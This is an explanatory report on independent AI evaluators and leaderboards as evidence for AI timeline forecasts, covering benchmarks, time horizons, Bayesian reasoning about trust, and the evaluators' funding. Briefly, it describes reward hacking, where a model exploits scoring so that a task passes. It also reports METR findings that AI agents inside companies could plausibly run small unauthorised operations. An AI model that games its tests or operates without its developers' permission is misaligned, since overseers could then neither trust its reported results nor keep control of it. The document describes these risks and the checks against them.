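# Independent evaluators and leaderboards as sources of evidence for AI timelines

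## Who measures AI progress from outside the laboratories, and who uses the results?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters choose different levels, so two timelines can differ by decades without contradicting each other. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

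Much of the evidence for AI timeline forecasts comes from the laboratories, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They know their models best, but they also sell them, and investors value the companies partly on what the models may soon do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the dates that Anthropic and OpenAI give, around 2027 and 2028, with a 2023 survey of AI academics, whose median for AGI was 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition. The gap gives forecasters a reason to look for figures from outside the laboratories, though it does not prove the laboratories wrong.

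Evaluators are bodies outside the laboratories that test their models or compile and publish results about them. One evaluator, the nonprofit METR, had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data when it assessed the company's progress in autumn 2026. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and one person's gain in speed does not carry over to a whole company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

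### How a test works

Most outside measurements of AI progress are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that allow models to be compared. The most obvious way a benchmark can mislead is through contamination, when test material gets into a model's training data and the model scores well on problems it has in effect already seen. Evaluators guard against this with a held-out set of problems that they keep from the laboratory. METR keeps some of its tasks private, so when it tests an openly available model, it has to find a hosting service that retains none of the data sent to it.

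A language model alone only produces text. To work on a long task, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and a budget during the test. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so choosing a harness is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, pick a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the larger test set six times per task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Keeping the two sets separate matters because tuning the harness on the test tasks would inflate the model's score.

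The staff then look for reward hacking, where a model gets a task marked as passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Even then, any low score may mean either that the model is weak or that the evaluator failed to bring out what it can do.

### The evaluators

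METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team led by Beth Barnes inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. It became a separate nonprofit in 2023. METR says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, so forecasting is a secondary use of its work. It tests models itself, on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its best-known product is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR does not promise to cover every model, and in spring 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

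Epoch AI is closer to a statistical office. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the group's founding to April 2022, when the nonprofit Rethink Priorities sponsored it; Epoch AI is now a tax-exempt nonprofit itself. Its seven founders, among them the present director Jaime Sevilla, set out to improve forecasts of AI whose effect would be as large as the industrial revolution's. They started by collecting data on the computing power used to train each model. As Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) explains, the organisation has since added a public dashboard of tests that its staff run on released models, and benchmarks of its own. The best known of these is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch AI also republishes other people's numbers. The figures in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* come directly from METR, so matching time horizons on the two websites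 are a single measurement.

LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes. Visitors type in a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer. Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) describes how the site turns these votes into a leaderboard (a public ranking by a common score) with a rating system like that of chess. The votes are not checked against correct answers, so the score measures what people like. The project started in early 2023 at the Sky Computing Lab of the University of California, Berkeley. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* names the team as Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and their adviser Ion Stoica. In April 2025 they announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which now has venture capital funding. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform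 LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported their promise to keep the testing ground neutral.

Artificial Analysis was a commercial project almost from the start. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron began it in 2023, after Hill-Smith had trouble choosing a model for a legal assistant he was building, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*. The company runs its own tests and compares more than 500 models on quality, speed and price. It also publishes a composite index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Its main readers are developers and firms deciding which model to buy, and it sells them advice and custom tests. Forecasters also use its results, which are carefully produced but intended mainly for those buyers.

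Academic groups build benchmarks, repeat other people's tests and, perhaps most usefully, check the evaluators. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique of LMArena, had authors at Princeton, Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere. Academics are not always disinterested, though. Several of that paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models on the leaderboard, and they wrote that this experience had prompted the study.

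| Evaluator | Began | Legal form | Where its figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | As ARC Evals; independent since 2023 | Nonprofit | Its own test runs |
| Epoch AI | April 2022 | Nonprofit | Its own test runs, plus data from others, including METR |
| LMArena (Arena) | 2023 | Company since 2025 | Votes by visitors |
| Artificial Analysis | 2023 | Company | Its own test runs |
| Academic groups | Various | Teams at universities and institutes | Their own benchmarks, replications and audits |

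### From a model to a date

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its time-horizon chart. At an 80% success rate, the model's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR warned the same day that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview came out while the Forecasting Research Institute was surveying its panel, between 20 April and 11 May. The survey asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 3 among the general public. Claude Mythos Preview reached that range more than seven months before the end of the year. The panel was forecasting the time horizon itself, so its forecasts are in effect scored against METR's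 measurements. The panel also estimated when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80%, and the median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The same experts' median year for AGI, assuming it comes before 2100, was 2050, so evidently one can accept METR's figures and still expect AGI to be a long way off.

The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizon as an input to its forecasts. The first method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), released with the project's scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, extended METR's trend until it reached the ability of a superhuman coder. The project's December 2025 model keeps that starting point. Forecasters extrapolate the METR graph, guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and find the date when the trend reaches it.

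If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a target *T* after *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was 4 hours and 49 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, or one month of full-time work, would take a little over five doublings. That would take three years at seven months per doubling, roughly METR's long-run trend, or about 20 months at four months per doubling, close to the more recent pace. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of a working year instead of a month, it would take another two years at the slower pace, or another 14 months at the faster.

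The AI Futures Project then adjusts this simple line. The trend may bend down if growth in computing power slows, or up if AI systems speed up AI research. Doublings may also get easier as horizons lengthen, since a system better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. The group says that data support only some of the model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasters also adjust the output by hand. Eli Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

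By August 2026 the group wanted something better than an outside benchmark. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The evidence on uplift was thin and contradictory. A METR study had estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed by the company, reported an average of 4 times. Daniel Kokotajlo settled on 2. The forecasters' alternative to an outside benchmark therefore relied partly on a laboratory's data about itself. In November, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest single reason for bringing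 their forecasts forward was METR's report on Anthropic.

### What a reader has to trust

Anyone who relies on a date from this chain is trusting the laboratory's conduct, the evaluator's honesty and independence, the validity of the test, and the inference from the test score to a date. These are best judged separately, because a good reason to trust one is not a reason to trust the others.

Laboratories can still influence outside evaluations through the models they provide and the evidence they let outsiders see. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, the version that had topped LMArena's ranking was not the one Meta released to the public. Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information in METR's report, and according to METR, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

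Those cuts make readers rely on METR's judgment more than they should have to, as METR itself admits. Readers do have reason to trust METR, which takes no money from AI companies and has a policy of disclosing any conflict of interest it cannot remove. But it depends on the companies for access and accepts free use of their models. It can also make honest mistakes, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical one that had affected its published time horizons.

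An honest evaluator can still use a test that measures the wrong thing. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge picked up over years. Writing for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tries to widen the test with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of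 the results useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calls the people at METR and the AI Futures Project honest and competent, but argues that their charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. His evidence is data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam is sceptical of fast timelines, yet here he prefers the laboratories' figures to the outside ones, which suggests that distrust of the laboratories is not the whole problem.

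Forecasters disagree about how to turn a score into a date. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, which METR (2025) said was motivated by significant disagreement over what measurements of AI research ability imply. The AI Futures Project's own complaint about the time-horizon method is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasts also depend on how quickly the doublings will speed up. In the group's model, a single setting controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, and a METR author noted in January 2026 that changing it can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's measurements so far offer little evidence on which value is right.

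## When can an outside measurement settle a disagreement about trust?

Suppose two people disagree about AI timelines because only one of them believes the laboratories' announcements. An outside evaluator then tests one of the announced models and publishes the result. Whether the result brings the two closer depends on what each already thinks of the evaluator and the test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much closer.

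Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 9 is fairly strong support for the hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

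### A worked example

In an invented example, a laboratory announces that its new model has reached a certain level of ability. Before the announcement, two forecasters both give a 30% probability that the model is that strong, and both think the laboratory would be 90% likely to make the claim if it were true. If the claim were false, the trusting forecaster thinks the laboratory would be 10% likely to make it anyway, while the sceptic thinks 80%. The trusting forecaster's likelihood ratio is therefore 9 and the sceptic's is 1.125, so the announcement raises their probabilities to 79% and 33% respectively. Because they had agreed about the model, the whole gap comes from their different opinions of the laboratory.

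An evaluator now confirms the claim. If both forecasters think the probability of this confirmation was 0.9 if T is true and 0.1 if T is false, each multiplies their odds of T by 9. Her probability of T rises to 97% and his to 81%.

But perhaps the sceptic thinks the evaluator relies too heavily on the laboratory for data or goodwill, and would confirm a false claim with probability 0.6. His ratio is then only 1.5, and he reaches 42%. She still moves to 97%, so the confirmation has widened their disagreement.

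| Stage | Trusting forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| After the announcement | 79% | 33% | 47 |
| After confirmation, if both trust the evaluator | 97% | 81% | 16 |
| After confirmation, if the sceptic doubts the evaluator | 97% | 42% | 55 |

Even complete trust in a measurement may not settle a disagreement. Suppose both forecasters put T at 95% and are asked whether AI will automate AI research by some given year. She puts the chance at 70% if T is true and 10% if it is false, while he puts it at 10% and 5%. Her forecast is 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 10%, or 67%, and his, calculated the same way, is about 10%. Testing the model again would hardly help, because even if they were certain of T, they would still be at 70% and 10%.

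An outside measurement should therefore narrow a disagreement when both sides trust the evaluator, think its errors are independent of the laboratory's, and interpret the score the same way. Even then, it may take more than one measurement. When two people apply the same likelihood ratio, the ratio between their odds stays the same (here, 8 to 1 before and after the confirmation), and the gap in percentage points closes only as both approach certainty. If the forecasters had started at 5% instead of 30%, the first trusted confirmation would have widened their gap from 27 points to 46, and a second, independent one would have cut it to 15. More surprising claims therefore require more outside evidence to narrow the disagreement.

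### Doubts about the evaluator

The sceptic's 0.6 could reflect a 37.5% chance that the evaluator is sound and a 62.5% chance that it is a rubber stamp, confirming nine claims in ten whether or not they are true. When it confirms this claim, his probability that it is a rubber stamp rises to 81%, a bigger change than the one in his view of the model. If it had refused to confirm the claim, that probability would have fallen to 21%, and he would have lowered T from 33% to 11%. An evaluator gains this kind of sceptic's trust mainly by sometimes contradicting laboratories.

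All of that is correct reasoning from his starting point. But Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, argue that people overestimate how much they can learn when both the facts and the source's credibility are uncertain. In their model, first impressions of a source have long-lasting effects, and too little trust is difficult to undo.

The sceptic's suspicion is plausible, at least in other industries. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Independent repeat measurements showed that 29% of audits under this system falsely put pollution below the legal limit. For particulates, auditors found 7% of plants over the limit when the true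 share was 59%. If auditors wrongly failed no plant, they passed 52 of every 59 violators, and a clean report multiplied the odds that a plant was compliant by only about 1.13, which is almost exactly the weight the sceptic gives to the laboratory's own word.

The researchers changed the audit system for a random half of the 473 plants. They assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, rechecked a fifth of their readings and, in the second year, paid them for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in other sectors.

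Not all AI evaluators are in the position of the Gujarat auditors. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies. The closer parallel is that evaluators depend on developers for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may use their models and in what form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors who need access to future models may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to withhold it. A second team could remeasure the same chimney in Gujarat, but a second team can retest an unreleased model only if the developer grants it access.

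Some of the proposed remedies resemble the Gujarat reform. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that regulators make companies pay for evaluations but not let them choose the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators, so that none grows too familiar with one developer, and having them disclose conflicts of interest. These measures work best against financial conflicts. Political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain, as the first paper concedes, and a sceptic may well suspect that an organisation that exists to look for dangers in AI has them.

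### Shared errors

An honest evaluator can still repeat a laboratory's mistake. If contamination has raised a model's score on a public benchmark and the laboratory sincerely reports that score, an evaluator that runs the same benchmark will get the same high score, however careful its staff are. The evaluator may confirm only one false claim in ten overall, but it will confirm nearly every false claim that has this cause. Bayes' rule therefore requires the probability that the evaluator confirms the claim, given that this laboratory has made it and it is false. A held-out test set lowers that probability, but it does not protect against a laboratory supplying a different version of the model from the one it sells.

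Agreement between two results is weaker evidence than it appears. Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, point out that most methods for judging whether a study has replicated only compare the two estimates, so they cannot distinguish a real effect that both studies found from an error that both made. In one of their examples, one study makes it practically certain that an effect exceeds a set threshold, while another study of the same question puts the probability at 50%. A second pair of studies puts it at 88% and 83%. When the researchers pool each pair, the probability is 81% for the first and 80% for the second. An evaluator whose figure differs from the laboratory's may therefore support the claim about as well as one whose figure matches.

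Independent teams also seem to disagree with earlier results more often than teams that include an original author. *Replication Studies* (2026) examined 86 replications. Of the 60 by independent teams, 14 got results inconsistent with the original, compared with one of the 26 that shared an author with it. The two groups also differed in topic and design, so shared authorship may not be the reason.

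### What a score implies

The forecasters have to agree that an evaluator has confirmed a laboratory's score before they can debate what the confirmation implies. The two scores will rarely be equal, so someone has to decide how close they must be. Science has no settled rule for this. Alongi and colleagues cite a project that applied thirteen measures of success to the same set of replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Forecasters can avoid some of this disagreement by saying before the test which scores would count as confirmation.

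Two people who accept the same measurement of an AI system's ability may still disagree about what that ability means for a timeline, and more data may not resolve the disagreement. Under a classic result, two people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule will end up agreeing if they see enough of the same evidence, provided they know how the evidence relates to the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, drop that assumption and let each person be slightly unsure how often a given signal would appear in each state of the world. Even a tiny uncertainty about this can leave the two people in substantial disagreement after an unlimited number of shared signals.

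The two people in this model come to agree about future signals but still disagree about the state of the world that produces them, because more than one state could have produced the same signals. Similarly, two forecasters could make identical predictions of next year's time horizons and never agree about when AI will automate research.

This result depends on how much weight people give to extreme possibilities. A small uncertainty can cause lasting disagreement when beliefs have fatter tails than a normal distribution, but not when they follow a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that beliefs can come very close for long periods before they separate again, so a few years of narrowing forecasts would not prove that two groups had come to interpret the scores the same way.

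### Counting evaluators

Agreement among three or four evaluators may reassure a forecaster who doubts one of them, but how much depends on what the evaluators have in common. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes between sources that use the same evidence, those that have similar backgrounds and those that confer. Epoch AI's copy of METR's time horizons is an extreme case of shared evidence.

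Their main example concerns two friends who both predict a storm. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and the friends pass them on imperfectly. The first friend's report raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends heard different forecasts, but only to 76% if they heard the same one. By the same arithmetic, a third friend would raise it to 91% or 79%. The probability can keep rising towards certainty if each friend heard a separate forecast, but it can never pass 80% if they all heard the same one, because repeating a forecast doesn't make it more reliable.

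A shared bias weakens a second confirmation even more. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, model a source that either reports the truth or is biased and always gives the same answer. The evaluator that both forecasters trusted fits this model if it has an 80% chance of being reliable, a 10% chance of confirming everything and a 10% chance of confirming nothing. Its confirmation raised the sceptic's probability to 81%. Confirmation from a second evaluator of the same kind, with separate reasons for going wrong, would raise it to 98%. If the two are always either both reliable or both biased in the same way, the second confirmation adds nothing and his probability stays at 81%. If there is a one-in-five chance that they are linked this way, his probability rises to 93%, and the second confirmation's likelihood ratio is nearly two-thirds lower than it would be if the evaluators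 were independent.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) show in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources of numerical estimates are equivalent to fewer independent ones, often remarkably few. In the simplest case, *n* equally precise sources whose errors all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent sources. At a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more evaluators cannot raise that number above two.

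Evaluators can share errors through their tasks, their access terms and their donors. If a task has a faulty scoring rule, everyone who uses it will have the same error. A laboratory can bias their reports in the same direction, even if every evaluator is honest, by giving them all the same unrepresentative version of its model or letting them publish only what it approves. Donors have a less direct influence. Without asking for any particular result, a donor may support people whose outlook it finds convincing, who then tend to test the same things and find the same results worth publishing. A shared donor is unlikely to affect whether an automatic scorer passes a piece of code, but it could affect how evaluators interpret the total score.

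Biomedicine offers some evidence that this matters in practice. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2018) compared 51,292 published claims about the effects of drugs on genes with the results of a large programme of automated experiments. Two papers agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they did not. The extra agreement did not indicate accuracy. Widely supported claims were about 45% more likely to replicate if they came from decentralised communities of researchers than if they came from centralised ones, where a few people take part in much of the work. Wide support from an entirely centralised community was no better evidence than a single paper. Claims supported by independent methods also replicated more often, though centralisation and the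 amount of support explained most of that difference when the researchers analysed all the factors together. AI evaluation is a much smaller field than biomedicine, so overlap between researchers is harder to avoid.

People are bad at allowing for overlap between their sources. In the experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), many participants counted the same information twice when it reached them through several channels, and their beliefs moved too far as a result. There is also not always a correct discount to apply. Pilditch and colleagues show that their method fails when someone hears only a summary from a person who has already combined the other reports. People who read about evaluations second-hand are often in this position.

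More varied evidence is not always stronger. Claveau and Grenier find that independent reliability always strengthens the evidence in their basic comparisons, but that testing different consequences of a hypothesis sometimes weakens the evidence. Repeating a test can also show that an instrument produces more than noise. Evaluators therefore have a reason to keep some tasks in common. If two teams run the same tasks on the same model and get different scores, one of them probably ran the test incorrectly. If they had used different tasks, they could not tell whether an error or the choice of tasks caused the difference.

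## Who pays the evaluators?

Donors pay for most of the work at METR and Epoch AI. LMArena and Artificial Analysis are businesses with investors, and their customers include laboratories whose models they rank.

Epoch AI gives the most detail about its donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with dates and amounts. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. It gave $2 million in June 2022, $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Smaller grants, such as $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centres, bring its total to $47.8 million. The other listed gifts with stated amounts add up to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 96% of this money, and Epoch AI could hardly replace it at short notice.

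Epoch AI also works under contract for companies and governments. It ran a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. OpenAI, which commissioned FrontierMath, had Epoch AI audit the benchmark's data in 2026. Other clients include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch AI does not state its fees, but it says grants and donations make up most of its funding. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidise its clients, and it puts any profit mainly into its public research.

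METR, which takes no money from AI companies, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the figure doesn't measure annual income. METR needs this much partly because it recruits from the same small pool of researchers as the AI companies, where salaries are rising.

METR names many of its donors but not how much each gave. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other supporters include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The public information may be incomplete, because METR's *How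 we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects that staff sort into six levels of confidentiality.

AI companies support METR in kind by giving it large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which they bill for model use. METR uses these tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so the support covers more than the cost of testing the companies' models.

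LMArena gets its money from investors and, increasingly, from laboratories. It raised $100 million in May 2025. In January 2026, it announced a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). Felicis, a venture firm, led the later round together with the asset management arm of the University of California, where the project began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many of the earlier investors also took part.

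LMArena launched its first commercial product, a paid evaluation service for AI labs and other businesses, in September 2025. The company lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its evaluations to improve their models. By December, its sales were running at more than $30 million a year. By June 2026 they had reached $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). At that rate, three months of sales bring in as much as Epoch AI's largest grant.

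The founders of Artificial Analysis first funded it themselves, when running all its tests cost only hundreds of dollars. According to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, the company now sells data and reports through a standard subscription at $417 a month per user, while larger customers negotiate a price that can include advice and custom tests. The founders said in a Latent Space interview, *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that they also run private benchmarks for companies that build AI. They have outside investors too, through the start-up programme AI Grant. Asked whether they paid laboratories full price for access to models or got special deals, one founder said there was a mix.

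### Customers

An evaluator that sells to laboratories has a reason to keep them happy. The Gujarat auditors, whom the plants chose and paid, show that this can distort results. LMArena seems the most exposed of the four, since laboratories are a main market for its only large source of revenue. Its chief executive told reporters that customers pay for what they use, not a recurring subscription, so an unhappy laboratory could presumably cut its spending quickly.

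LMArena sells laboratories detailed analysis of how its users respond to their models, and ranks the same models by those users' votes. A laboratory could pay to learn what voters like, train its next model to match and rise in the ranking without anyone tampering with a vote. According to The Next Web, LMArena's chief executive says the company competes for the same money as companies that supply human feedback for training models.

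LMArena's defence is that its method is open source, so others can inspect it. Artificial Analysis has a rule that providers cannot pay for results, changes to its method or a place on its website. When a laboratory gives it private access to a model, its staff later rerun the tests from accounts that the laboratory cannot recognise as theirs, in case the public is getting something different. The founders of Artificial Analysis say no laboratory has objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot cheat.

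Competition between customers safeguards a ranking against favouritism, because OpenAI would have reason to complain if LMArena favoured Google. This competition is less useful for timelines, which depend on how fast the whole field is moving. If a test exaggerated how fast every laboratory's models were improving, no laboratory would have grounds to complain, and all of them might welcome it.

There is so far little evidence that customers' money has changed a published score. Fees for LMArena's paid service cannot have caused its best-known controversy, over the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered, because that happened in April 2025, five months before the service existed. Artificial Analysis has a clear motive to please some of the companies it measures, but that doesn't show that it has done so.

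An evaluator can depend on laboratories without selling them anything. METR had refused money from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was possible only because all four took part. The study examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission, and METR needed access to the companies' internal models.

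### Donors who worry about AI

Donors can have preferences about results too. According to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, Open Philanthropy was one of the largest funders of work to reduce AI risk and the main charitable vehicle of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Someone who thinks AI risk is exaggerated might suspect that such donors favour measurements that make AI look fast-moving and dangerous. METR also has a reason to produce such measurements, because rapid growth in AI capabilities makes a stronger case for donating than no growth would. METR's *Why donate?* presents its finding that time horizons double about every seven months as central to forecasts of AI's transformative effects.

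METR has publicised work that sceptics of fast timelines were happy to quote, which would be hard to explain if it were simply trying to raise alarm about AI. In one of its best-known studies, a randomised trial, experienced open-source developers worked on their own software projects with and without AI tools. *June* (2025), a METR progress report, states that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, even though they believed it was speeding them up. The trial covered early-2025 tools in one setting, and later tools may well have done better.

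METR also tells its donors things that might reassure them. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) reported that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorised operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. Both findings appear on the first page, along with a warning that more robust operations would become substantially more plausible within months.

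These examples count against the idea that METR suppresses unalarming results, but they are weaker evidence about how it chooses its questions. Many of its staff had spent years in or around AI safety before they joined, including Ajeya Cotra, who came from Open Philanthropy. People with that background naturally want to know whether AI can do AI research or escape control, so they test software engineering and cybersecurity. That choice matters a great deal because, by METR's own estimate, horizons are far shorter for visual computer use than for software. Even if every test is honest, the tests METR chooses can make AI progress look faster than a different set would.

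A donor can influence an evaluator's work without asking for a particular result. Donors who are worried about AI have good reason to want accurate figures, because exaggerated ones would lead to badly timed decisions and make the evaluator less credible when it had a real warning to give. This makes deliberate distortion less likely, but an outlook shared by donor and evaluator can still influence what gets measured.

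METR and Epoch AI are somewhat less independent of each other than they look, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences have supported both. The two evaluators also built a benchmark together, MirrorCode, in which AI agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code.

Investors in AI might also like to see rapid progress, because a steep curve supports the case for buying shares as well as a worried donor's case for caution. Having both kinds of funder therefore doesn't guarantee that their biases cancel out, at least on the speed of progress.

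### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025 Epoch AI's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced a start-up called Mechanize with two other Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, and eventually aimed to automate all work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Mechanize called its potential market "absurdly large", citing worldwide wages of around $60 trillion a year. Barnett had already left Epoch AI, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month.

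Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic saw the announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch AI's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable models. The critics thought that an organisation funded largely to help society prepare for AI had trained and supported people who would now speed up its development, which was almost the opposite of the complaint about alarmism. Some asked whether Epoch AI should return unspent grants if its outlook had changed since donors made them.

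Whether anyone was betrayed depends on what Epoch AI had promised. It now describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good, and acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance it. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said during the controversy that his staff held a range of views, and that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more and on balance favoured faster development. Funding from donors who cared about AI risk had evidently not led the organisation to share all their fears.

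The critics Dyos quotes did not point to any figure published by Epoch AI that the founders' plans had distorted. But the departures expose a conflict of interest that rules about donations cannot cover. A researcher who hopes to start an AI company has a financial interest in the technology before owning any shares, and may learn things at a nonprofit that are worth money elsewhere.

The commenter casebash expected the episode to make it harder for Epoch AI to raise money from people worried about catastrophic risk (*casebash's Shortform*). That has not happened with its main donor, Coefficient Giving, whose grants in 2026 came to $26.1 million, more than the $21.8 million it had given in all previous years combined. Coefficient Giving seems willing to fund an organisation whose staff disagree with it about AI risk, but the grants don't show how it would react to a run of unwelcome data.

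### Shares in AI companies

Evaluators, their staff and their donors may also have investments in the AI industry. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, since an AI boom would increase both demand for its research and the value of its shares, but it also gives a supplier of data on AI progress a financial interest in that progress. Epoch AI does not say how large the holdings are, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the incentive is.

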